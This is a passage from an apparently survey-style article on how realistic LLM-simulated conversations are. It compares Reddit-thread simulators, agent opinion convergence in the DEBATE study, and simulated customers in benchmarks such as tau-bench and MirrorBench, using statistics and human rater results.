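The missing replies explain only part of the failure. With GPT-5.4-mini, the median OASIS comment has 56 words, compared with 19 for real comments, and 35% of OASIS comments open by agreeing, compared with 6% of real ones. OASIS agents wrote 14 comments in reply to a post asking whether a monitor is better than a TV for gaming. All 14 mentioned a desk, three opened with the same sentence, and in five the agent said it had come late to the debate.

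SynthPAI has the opposite fault. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues created it in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) for privacy research, to test how well language models can guess someone's age, income or home town from what they write without the legal and ethical problems of using real people's comments. In each round, an agent may reply to an earlier comment, with a preference for comments near the top and exchanges it has already joined. In the ThreadBench tests, 85% of SynthPAI's comments were replies and the median comment had seven words. Under the post about monitors, 31 of the 80 comments began with "yep" or "yeah".

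SynthPAI had done well in an earlier human test, in which 40 people looked at single comments and said whether each was real. They were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. They judged 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be human, so they tended to assume a comment was real. As with the four-turn snippets of phone calls, they probably saw too little at a time to notice the repetition.

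### Why ThreadPDG scores higher

ThreadPDG starts from a real thread under the same post. A program copies the thread's reply structure and the approximate length of each comment. A language model then divides the discussion into branches, each consisting of a top-level comment and everything below it. In a separate prompt, it reads the real comments and writes a plan for each position, covering details such as the point to make, the tone and how the comment relates to the one it answers. A writer model, which gets a persona but never sees the real comment, turns each plan into a new comment.

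The program repeats this to produce up to three drafts, then assembles the final thread from their branches, choosing those that bring it close to a target on the ThreadBench metrics. The target is another real thread, picked at random. For each metric, the program takes the difference between the target's score and the assembled thread's score, divides it by the width of the middle half of real scores, and squares it. It adds up the results with fixed weights, then swaps branches between drafts until no single swap reduces the total.

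The seed threads and targets come from different pools than the test threads, so ThreadPDG has no advance access to the answers. But it has two large advantages over its rivals. It reuses real reply trees, which is why it passes on average depth in all eight domains with all three models, including GPT-4o-mini. It also optimises the same metrics used to score it.

Results for a single draft, with no selection of branches, help separate these effects. With GPT-5.4-mini, one draft passes 44 of the 96 combinations of metric and domain, and three drafts pass 78. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures are 46 and 78. Planning from a real thread is therefore enough to beat the other simulators easily, but over 40% of the final passes for these two models come from selecting branches by the metrics. GPT-4o-mini gains much less from selection, rising from 22 passes to 27, possibly because its drafts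 contain few good branches.

Rewriting prompts without such a template achieved much less in MiroBench. Over 12 rounds, a program proposed changes to the personas and writing instructions, ran the simulation again and kept those that reduced the gap to real threads. Before the changes, OASIS with GPT-4o-mini passed neither the Mann–Whitney test nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on any metric. Afterward, at most three of the 12 metrics passed Mann–Whitney in any domain, and at most one passed Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

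The sizes of the differences support the ranking of the simulators. With GPT-5.4-mini, Cliff's delta averages 0.78 for OASIS, 0.53 for SynthPAI and 0.08 for ThreadPDG, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 between two groups of real threads. Pass rates alone can hide differences between simulators. With GPT-4o-mini in the camera domain, ThreadPDG and SynthPAI both pass two of the 12 metrics, but ThreadPDG is considerably closer to real threads, with an average delta of 0.31 compared with 0.53 for SynthPAI.

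A simulated discussion can score well and still contain conversational mistakes. In ThreadPDG's version of the monitor discussion, one user asks a question and another replies, "Thanks, that clears it up!" The mistake wouldn't affect any of the metrics, because the reply tree and the mix of comments are realistic. ThreadPDG also needs a real discussion to copy, so it can't predict how people would discuss a post with no replies yet. Yu and colleagues present ThreadPDG as a case study and leave simulators that don't need a real discussion to future research.

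### What readers noticed

Yu and colleagues also asked people to tell the real threads from the simulated ones. Each of their 240 pairs, 80 for each simulator, had a real thread and a simulated one under the same post. The 436 raters whose answers they kept each saw eight pairs and answered "Thread A", "Thread B" or "Cannot distinguish". The median pair received 15 answers.

| | Pairs "not distinguished" from real |
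|---|---|
| ThreadPDG | 78.7% |
| OASIS | 61.1% |
| SynthPAI | 58.7% |

A pair counts as not distinguished when the votes for the simulated thread and the "Cannot distinguish" votes together outnumber the votes for the real thread. Tied pairs are excluded. For example, if seven of 15 raters pick the real thread, five pick the simulated one and three cannot tell, the pair counts as not distinguished, eight votes to seven, even though the real thread is the most popular answer.

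This rule makes the percentages hard to interpret, because a perfect simulator would have no fixed score. If 15 raters all picked a thread at random, about 50% of pairs would count as not distinguished. If a fifth of their answers were "Cannot distinguish" and the rest were random picks, the figure would be about 79%. ThreadPDG's 78.7% may therefore mean that raters were guessing, or that they had some ability to spot its threads but often answered "Cannot distinguish". Including some pairs of two real threads, without telling the raters, would have shown what score to expect from a perfect simulator.

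Comparing the simulators with each other is more informative, because the same rule applies to all of them. With at most 80 pairs each, every percentage is uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction. ThreadPDG's lead is probably real, but the gap between OASIS and SynthPAI is too small to be meaningful.

The conditions may also have made simulated threads harder to spot. Yu and colleagues removed links and images from both threads in each pair, which took away a clue, since about 3% of real comments contained links and no OASIS or SynthPAI comments did. Raters could also skim. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under two minutes, but a rater could spend under eight seconds on each of the 16 threads and still be counted.

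Even allowing for all this, OASIS did far better with raters than on the statistical tests, partly because the tests compare 150 threads with 150 others, while a rater sees one pair at a time. Some real threads have no replies below the top level, so one flat thread is weak evidence, but 150 of them are conclusive. Other signs, such as the long, similar comments, were visible within a single thread. Raters may have missed them because nobody had told them what to look for, and because fluent comments on the right topic are easy to accept as real.

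The human test measures whether threads are believable, and the metrics measure how closely they match real ones statistically, so which result matters more depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know how arguments develop in replies can't use OASIS as it stands, even if its threads convince readers. For filling a demonstration website with plausible comments, the readers' judgment matters more than the distribution of reply depths.

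### Training a program to spot the difference

If a simulator optimises the benchmark's metrics, neither those metrics nor the human raters are a good check on it. Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish real text from simulated text, without specifying in advance which differences it should use.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, did this with single replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Nine open models imitated particular users, and a classifier learned to separate their replies from human ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be right 50% of the time, but it was right at least 85% when the models had only a description of the user. Giving the models ten examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made detection harder, while the description made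 almost no difference.

The researchers also tried a form of selection similar to ThreadPDG's. Each model wrote 20 replies, and a simpler classifier, trained on features such as word length, emoji and toxicity, picked the one that looked most human. The main classifier then judged the selected replies. It used the text itself rather than those features, so it was a more independent check than ThreadBench's metrics are for ThreadPDG. Selection typically lowered the main classifier's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points and never brought it down to 50%. Most of these models were small and are now old, so newer ones might do better.

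The replies that looked most human were also usually not the ones closest in meaning to what the real user had written. Pagan and colleagues measured this closeness on a scale where 1 is identical. On Bluesky, the median was 0.51 when they chose the closest of the 20 replies, and 0.32 when they chose the one that looked most human. This comparison favors the first method, which requires the real reply. Still, the two methods picked the same reply only 5 to 10% of the time, hardly more often than chance.

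## Do groups of agents change their opinions as groups of people do?

*DEBATE* provides human discussions in which every participant also gave a private opinion before and after. Researchers who simulate discussions to forecast public opinion care mostly about how opinions change. They need this kind of data to check their simulations, because a Reddit thread records what people wrote but not whether anyone changed their mind.

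### Four strangers and six short chats

The researchers recruited 2,832 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put them in 708 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements. Seven were claims about the world, such as "Angels are real" and "Regular fasting will improve your health". The other 100 came from large opinion surveys and covered subjects such as euthanasia, tariffs and corruption. The researchers picked statements on which people's answers varied widely, so that most groups would start out divided.

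Each session lasted 25 to 30 minutes. Participants first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale, from −2.5 ("certainly disagree") to +2.5 ("certainly agree"), and gave their reasons. In each of three rounds, they had two minutes to write a short public post, like a tweet. They then read a partner's post and chatted with that partner for four minutes. Partners changed every round, so each person met the other three once. At the end, everyone rated the statement privately again.

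A "group" here is therefore four people who talk in rotating pairs. They never talk all together, so nobody can side with a majority, watch two others argue or keep quiet. Opinions can still spread, because someone may repeat in the second round what a partner said in the first. But the results may not carry over to meetings or online threads, where everyone can talk together.

The benchmark keeps only the 697 groups, with 2,788 people, that finished every stage and wrote enough messages about the topic.

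### An agent for each participant

Every participant has a counterpart agent. Its instructions contain the person's age, education, politics, religion, job and other details, along with their first private rating, their reasons and their first public post. The instructions also allow the agent to keep or change its opinion.

The researchers run the agents in two ways. In next-message prediction, an agent reads the real conversation so far and writes only the participant's next message. Every prediction starts from human text, so mistakes can't build up from one message to the next. In full simulation, the agents write everything after the first posts, including the final private ratings.

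A fully simulated chat soon departs from the real one, so its later messages have no exact human counterparts. The researchers therefore compare each simulated message with all the relevant messages that the real person wrote in the same round. GPT-5-mini rates the stance of every message on the six-point scale. The main measure, the stance gap, is the distance between the agent's position and the person's. The table gives average gaps for the seven claims about the world.

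| Stance gap, in scale points | Next message | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.58 | 1.76 |

The gap widened for every model once the agents had to rely on their own earlier text. For GPT-4o-mini, the score for overlap in wording between the agents' messages and the real ones fell from 0.10 with the real history to 0.07 in full simulation.

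But similarity to the original message is a weak target, because two people with the same opinion would word a reply differently, and so might one person on different days. The overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "I don't trust the news" and "I do trust the news" score 0.8, although they mean the opposite. "I don't trust the news" and "Reporters just lie to us" score 0. The models scored between 0.05 and 0.10 in these tests, and without a second person's attempt at the same replies, it is hard to know how much higher a good simulation should score. The stance gap avoids this problem because it ignores wording.

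### Opinions that drift together

An agent could be a little wrong about each message and still get the outcome of the discussion right, so the researchers also measure how far a group's opinions spread out, using the standard deviation of its four members' opinions. Suppose a group starts at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 and ends at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average opinion is 0 both times, but the standard deviation falls from 1.80 to 0.50 because the two people with strong views have given them up.

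The next table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions in groups that the researchers kept out of training. A more negative number means opinions converged more. The researchers fine-tuned the models on chats from the other groups.

| Change in spread | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | −0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.179 | −0.345 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | −0.106 | −0.062 |
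| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.326 | −0.579 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | −0.145 | −0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.348 | −0.476 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | −0.118 | −0.222 |

People's opinions barely converged in half an hour of chat. The opinions of agents without fine-tuning converged two to six times as much. This fits other studies' finding that agents agree too much in simulated conversation, but here the excess agreement also appeared in their private ratings.

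A benchmark that scores only public posts can miss differences between models and people that appear in private ratings. On a separate set of statements, Llama's public posts converged about as much as people's did (−0.101 against −0.113), but its private ratings converged almost six times as much as people's (−0.468 against −0.081).

The standard deviation of four numbers is unstable, so the researchers tried other measures on 39 groups. The average distance between two members' posts fell by 0.07 among people and 0.41 among Llama agents. Private ratings in these groups also shifted in opposite directions, on average by 0.36 towards disagreement among people and 0.14 towards agreement among agents. The pattern held when the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini's stance labels with human ones in 20 groups, and when they changed how much randomness the model used in choosing words.

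The agents seem to yield too readily to their conversation partners. For each participant, the researchers compared the first partner's starting opinion with the direction in which the participant's opinion later moved. The models whose groups converged most also responded most strongly to the partner's starting opinion.

In the DeGroot model, an older model of opinion change, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. The researchers fitted a simple version to the human data, using only each participant's first partner. The best weight on a person's own opinion was about 0.86 for public posts and 0.92 for private ratings. With the public-post weight, someone at +1.5 whose partner is at −1.5 would move to about +1.1 in their next post. The researchers note that a formula like this can compete with language models at predicting stances, although it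 produces no text.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the same kind of model to 20 rounds of discussion among agents, and it described their opinions almost perfectly. The paper also fitted an extended version in which everyone keeps some attachment to their starting opinion. In that version, the agents put over 80% of the weight on the discussion and the rest on their starting opinions. People who keep averaging their opinions like this, but without any attachment to their starting opinions, all end up with the same opinion.

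Convergence also depends on what the agent can remember. Removing the first private opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's memory roughly doubled convergence, from −0.28 to −0.57 for posts and from −0.32 to −0.59 for private ratings. The model apparently needs a written reminder of its position to maintain it, whereas a person would not.

### One participant and two imitations

In one example chat, an agent certainly disagreed that news organisations do well at reporting on government leaders, because billionaires own the big outlets. One partner called the agent "blind or a moron". After three rounds, the agent still certainly disagreed.

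The unmodified Llama agent started from the same opinion and ended at "certainly agree". Its partners kept proposing independent fact-checkers, watchdog bodies and more diverse newsrooms. The agent welcomed each idea, then treated these proposals as reasons to think that the news was already good. In the middle of one chat, it added a note in brackets that its view had "slightly shifted". Its instructions mentioned that it could change its belief, and it may have taken changing as part of the role, although a person told the same thing could keep their opinion.

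The fine-tuned agent ended at "certainly disagree", like the participant. But its second chat is much less convincing, because three replies in a row, from both speakers, repeat almost the same two sentences, beginning with "tumultuous yes". The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that imitated meetings in CoCoEval also repeated itself too much. An agent that repeats itself like this will tend to keep its opinion, so a simulation can match human stubbornness for the wrong reason.

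### What fine-tuning improved

The researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 17,000 examples to write the next message a real participant had written. They did not train it on whole discussions or on how opinions change, yet its groups then converged much more like human groups. Fewer agents also moved from the ends of the scale to the middle than before fine-tuning.

The researchers score these simulations at three levels: a single opinion, one person's change of opinion, and the change in one group's spread of opinions. The table shows Llama's average errors for private ratings in full simulation.

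| Average error | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single opinion | 1.81 | 0.98 |
| One person's change of opinion | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| One group's change in spread | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The last row shows that the earlier good result holds only on average. Fine-tuned Llama groups converged by an average of 0.062 and human groups by 0.096, a difference of 0.034. But for a typical group, the simulation was wrong by 0.56, far more than the average change. Some simulated groups converged too much and others too little, so the errors mostly cancelled out. A researcher could use this model to estimate how much groups converge on average, but not to predict which groups will.

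Better predictions about individuals don't guarantee better predictions about groups either. Suppose four people's final opinions are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. One simulator predicts −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and another predicts −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Both are wrong by one point for every person, but the first gets the spread right (a standard deviation of 1.12) and the second reduces it to 0.50. Across the models in *DEBATE*, errors on single opinions and on changes of opinion were almost perfectly correlated, while errors on the spread were less closely correlated with them.

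Fine-tuning helped less on statements outside the training data. On these, Qwen and Mistral groups still converged two to four times as much as people did, although Llama groups came close to the human figures. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and kept the one that best predicted messages from the test groups. This gives the fine-tuned models a small advantage, but choosing among a few copies is unlikely to explain why errors fell by almost half.

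It is unclear whether any of these results hold for stronger models. The fine-tuned models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the best commercial models tested, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are small and now old. Qwen3.5-4B is newer than Llama-3.1-8B and converged more, but it has half as many parameters.

### Persuasion or the same answer twice

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and a puzzle with a correct answer. Each group sees four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, because only those cards could break the rule. In the human groups, 11% of people chose correctly before the discussion and 33% afterwards.

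The study replayed 100 of these group chats. Each agent received one participant's first answer and an instruction to defend it, but not the solution. The study then counted the groups whose members all gave the same final answer.

The share of human groups that agreed fully is 24% if silent members are counted as keeping their last recorded answer, and 57% if only people who posted a message are counted. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, while agents almost always spoke. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. In that comparison, 51.1% of human groups agreed fully, compared with 85.2% of agent groups in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering.

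The study then changed one condition at a time, using all 100 groups.

| Groups in full agreement | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discussion | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| No early stopping | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| No early stopping, other agents' messages hidden | 31.0% | 91.0% |
| Standard discussion, words in place of letters and numbers | 80.0% | 98.7% |

Stopping a discussion once the agents agreed made almost no difference to the figures, though it could have inflated them. When the agents could not see one another's messages, agreement collapsed in chat mode, so they had been influencing one another. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups still agreed, all on the correct answer, because the agents had dropped the answers they were supposed to defend and had each solved the puzzle alone.

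With cards labelled "maple" or "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agents that share a model can therefore reach consensus without persuading each other or knowing the answer. When every agent in a simulation runs on the same model, researchers can't tell from the final agreement how much of it the discussion caused.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether discussion changes agents' political opinions, using six language models. Agents exchanged arguments and often changed position, but they changed about as much when they couldn't see what the others had written. They changed much less when their starting positions were restated. The researchers also built agents from real participants in a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, where ordinary citizens discussed a policy question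 and answered surveys along the way. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys.

*DEBATE* ran three checks on what causes its agents' opinions to converge, and none of them hid the partners' messages. The agents do respond to their partners' positions, so influence probably explains part of the convergence, but the drift in private ratings could also come from the model's own leanings.

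### People do not always hold their ground

How much people converge depends on the setting, so a simulator has no fixed human rate to match. In the deliberative polls that *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses as a standard, the standard deviation of people's beliefs fell by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. Convergence was also small in *DEBATE*, though the format was quite different.

In the study of the card puzzle, by contrast, agents' opinions converged less than people's did in a classroom discussion. Twenty students in Japan, in five groups, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for jobs and those who had not began with clearly different opinions, and the discussion closed about three quarters of the gap. Agents given the students' opinions replayed the discussion and closed only about a third as much of the gap, whether or not they were told to stay in character.

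Agents may agree too much on a logic puzzle and too little on an ethical question. The classroom study is small and ran each simulation only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to apply the same correction, such as adding a fixed amount of disagreement, to every simulated group.

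## Does a simulated user behave like a real one?

When simulated groups agree too easily, the researcher gets a wrong forecast. A simulated customer who is too easy to deal with distorts the score of the AI assistant it talks to.

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The assistant being tested uses software tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and marks the task as a success or failure.

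*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows two chats from one τ-bench task, in which a customer returns an air purifier. Asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273". The assistant fails to identify the customer and asks again. When GPT-4o plays the customer, it gives the same facts in a full sentence, and the assistant finds the order at once. The human takes eight turns to finish and GPT-4o takes three. A benchmark can't test whether the assistant copes with bare fragments if its simulated users always write full sentences, or whether the assistant can calm a customer down if those users stay polite after a mistake.

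### Predicting a user's next message

For *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, mostly GPT-3.5. They gave the simulator a user's opening message and the chatbot's answer, and it either wrote the user's next message or indicated that the user would end the conversation. They then used 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style to compare the simulator's output with what the user really wrote.

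The study began with nine open models and prompts by 12 writers, then ran the best prompts with three models on 100,000 English conversations. Most scores are correlations across conversations, for example between the lengths of the simulated and real replies. The correlations were low for every model, and the choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model.

The task explains part of this. Twelve people who had not written the original messages also tried to continue the conversations, and they matched the real users' wording, meaning and style no better than the models did. They did better than the models on grammar and on predicting when a user would stop. *DEBATE* had no such human comparison for its word-overlap scores, but the wording result suggests that people would normally score low there too.

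The simulators continued the conversation 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model, and all of them predicted when conversations would end less accurately than a coin flip would. A simulated customer who never gives up lets a weak assistant keep trying until it succeeds.

Simulators came closest to users whose opening message was long, polite and free of typing errors. The simulators' replies varied little between conversations, so they matched a person mainly when that person wrote like a language model. Simulated tests therefore represent other users poorly. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were the worst stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

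The chats and models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In July 2026, Ivey and colleagues published a revised version that again uses 100,000 WildChat conversations. They conclude that models imitate only a narrow range of human dialogue.

### Human to the judge, but not in vocabulary

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whole conversations. It uses 795 real conversations from four public collections. A language model reads each one and describes what the user wanted and how they came across. The simulator receives this description and talks to an assistant, which sees the real conversation so that it can follow the same course. The benchmark scores only the user's side.

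Three of its six measures come from an LLM judge, which rates how closely the simulated user resembles the real one, picks which of the two sounds more human, and assesses, without comparing the two, whether the simulated user seems realistic. The other three measure how varied the vocabulary is.

One of these is the moving-average type-token ratio. The plain ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, but it falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The moving average avoids this by calculating the ratio in a window of fixed length, sliding the window along one word at a time and averaging the results. Take the message "my order my order is late" and a window of four words:

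- "my order my order" has two different words out of four, or 0.50.
- "order my order is" has three, or 0.75.
- "my order is late" has four, or 1.00.

MirrorBench measures the richness of a simulated user's vocabulary, averaged over windows of 50 words. It then subtracts the average for human text from the same collection and divides by the human standard deviation. If people average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a simulator at 0.90 scores +2. The best score is zero, since a simulator with a richer vocabulary than real users is also unrealistic.

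Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored best with the judge overall. In ClariQ, a collection in which users answer clarifying questions about a search, Claude's simulated users had a more varied vocabulary than the real ones. In QULAC, a similar collection, every simulator's vocabulary was less varied than people's. The QULAC result is weak evidence because the human texts there are too short for the measure's 50-word window. The measure falls back to the plain ratio of distinct words to total words, so a simulator could score lower just by writing more.

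The ranking also depends on what the judge has to decide. On general chats, GPT-4o beat Claude on resemblance to the real user (0.55 to 0.45), but Claude won more of the comparisons with real users (0.65 to 0.50, where 0.50 means that the judge cannot tell them apart). Claude Sonnet 4 was itself the judge in both cases. When other models judged GPT-4o's simulated users, the resemblance score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and the highest came from GPT-4o. Hathidara and colleagues warn that changing the judge can reorder simulators as well as shift their scores, but the experiment with other judges had only one simulator, so it shows only the shift.

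Making a simulated user sound more human can also move it away from the task. When the researchers cut the description of the user to a topic of a few words, Claude's win rate on ClariQ rose from 0.62 to 0.84, but its resemblance to the real user fell slightly. In one general chat, the real user had asked whether Joe was faster than Mark, given how each compared with Mary. GPT-4o, given only the topic, asked whether Usain Bolt was faster than a cheetah. A person might ask that, but the question no longer tests whether the assistant can solve the original puzzle.

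### The assistant's score with real people

By design, MirrorBench does not measure whether the assistant succeeds. Zhou and colleagues measured it by having 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
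| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in 77.8% with the most favourable of 31 simulators. A developer who used that simulator would see about six failures for every ten that occurred with people. The gap is usually smaller, but the assistant succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than with people.

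Four models that developers had trained to imitate users erred in the opposite direction, and assistants succeeded less often with them than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realistic behaviour. For example, an assistant is unlikely to book the right flight if the simulated customer forgets which one to ask for.

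To compare simulators, the researchers built the User-Sim Index. It averages six scores out of 100, four for behaviour, one for the assistant's success rate and one for the ratings that users give the assistant afterwards. The score for each behaviour is

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of both rates)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. With this formula, a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower the score sharply. In one set of tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and the simulator never did, so it scored 0 for that behaviour. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 when the researchers scored groups of people against one another.

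A simulator's manner does not predict its effect on the assistant's success rate very well. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gaps between the assistant's success rate with people and its rate with the simulator. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, yet its average gap was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for its reactions to errors but had a gap of 17.2 points. Zhou and colleagues say that simulators put the assistant in an "easy mode". The success rates support this, but the study does not show which of the simulators' habits makes the tasks easier.

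The 63.6% also depends on the database check, and people often disagreed with that check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed it as successful, perhaps because the assistant had found another acceptable solution. Simulators can't replace these human ratings, since on the questionnaire after each chat, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

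The human participants were also acting. They lived in the United States, had no purifier to return and got their goals from written instructions, so real customers might be even vaguer or angrier.

### Harder customers

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

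| | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Average gap in the assistant's success rate | | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and a little less forthcoming, but it hedged too much, and the assistant's success rate moved further from its rate with human users. In CoCoEval, the models that continued real meetings similarly overdid their faults when the prompt listed them.

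*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the handwritten prompt with an automatic search. For each task, a program writes ten personas that change how the customer talks but not what the customer wants. Simulated customers with these personas talk to an assistant. A classifier estimates how human each customer looks from 19 features, such as words per turn and the rate of pushback, and a second score rewards personas that together cover the range of real users. A language model then rewrites the program to raise both scores, repeating the cycle up to 70 times.

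The instructions that survived were concrete, such as not giving an order number in the first message or answering only one of the assistant's questions at a time. The researchers then had 16 people read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the real customers to be human 80.0% of the time, the customers with evolved personas 80.4% and the default simulator's customers 46.5%. These judgments are better evidence than the classifier's scores, which the search was designed to raise.

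The researchers also tested whether training with difficult customers improves an assistant. They trained two copies of Gemma 4 on the same amount of data, one only on successful conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included the evolved personas. They then tested both copies against four harsher simulators, which played skeptical, incoherent, impatient or confused customers. The second copy's success rate was higher by a relative 17% on retail tasks and 8% on airline and retail tasks combined.

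Then 36 people held 239 live chats with the two assistants on 30 of the benchmark's tasks.

| With real people | Trained on default simulator | Trained with evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The researchers report a 23% rise in success, which is 6.9 percentage points. With roughly 120 chats for each assistant, that gap could easily be due to chance, although the drop in unwanted actions also suggests an improvement. The test may also have favored the second assistant, which had been trained with evolved personas that held information back. The test's interface showed participants the facts of their case piece by piece, so they could not reveal everything at the start either. The success rates are not comparable with the 63.6% in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used a different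 assistant and gave participants all their instructions at once.

A developer who mainly wants to find faults may not need a simulator that behaves like a typical customer. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulator partly by how many distinct failures it brings out in the assistant and how widely it makes the assistant use its tools. One measure of tool use, based on entropy, works as follows for an assistant with four tools. It is 0 if every call goes to the same tool, 0.5 if the calls split evenly between two and 1 if they spread evenly over all four. VISTA's realism score comes from an LLM judge that checks the simulated user against its own profile, goal and background knowledge, with no human conversation for comparison. It therefore measures consistency, and a simulator could score perfectly without talking like a real customer.

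### Simulators trained on real customers

Fine-tuning models on real chats might produce realistic customers if prompting doesn't. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that prompted models simulated maths students poorly and that fine-tuned ones did much better, though they were still limited. The largest test of this kind in customer service comes from the telecoms company Orange. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues fine-tuned small models of at most about a billion parameters on 87,677 technical support chats between customers and human advisers.

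For each test chat, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of the customer's role and another of the adviser's. Each model then played both sides, switching descriptions at every turn. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of chats without knowing which were real, and picked the more realistic one or declared a draw. The researchers converted the 333 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

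| | Elo rating for realism |
|---|---|
| Real chats | 1111 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 1103 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 992 |
| Gemma 3 270M, fine-tuned | 947 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 845 |

On the usual Elo scale, an 8-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the volunteers could hardly tell Qwen's chats from real ones. The 266-point gap between real chats and GPT-4o-mini's means the real ones would win about 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones might do better with a prompt alone. The real chats may also have lost some votes because the company had replaced names and addresses with invented ones, some of which read oddly.

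Veyret and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real chats from Qwen's, and it was right 97.7% of the time. As with the Reddit threads in ThreadBench, a program trained on thousands of examples can find patterns that a person reading one pair misses. The classifier was less accurate on single customer messages, at 77.9% for Qwen's. Some of the signs may therefore accumulate over a whole chat or appear in the adviser's messages, which Qwen also wrote.

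GPT-4o-mini, acting as the LLM judge, ranked the customers in the opposite order from the volunteers. For coherence, it gave the customers it had simulated 4.98 out of 5, Qwen's 4.82 and the real ones 4.52. A developer who chose a simulator by that score would have picked GPT-4o-mini, which the volunteers found least realistic.

Veyret and colleagues did not test an assistant against their simulated customers, so it is unknown whether Qwen's customers would bring its success rate closer to the rate with human customers. The specially trained models in the τ-bench study give reason for caution, since they too had learned to write like people. Technical support also depends on plausible faults and repairs, and volunteers who were not support experts could have missed a customer whose router behaved in an impossible way.

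## How far do human raters agree, and what do they miss?

Many studies of simulated conversation use human readers as the final test, as Orange did with its customer chats. This practice owes much to *Generative Agents* (2023), which made believability a common standard for agents built on language models. Its simulated town had 25 agents who planned their days, met and talked. Each agent's memory held its observations, its plans and its "reflections", which are general conclusions drawn from earlier memories. The researchers tested whether each kind of memory made the agents more believable.

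### Interviews in a simulated town

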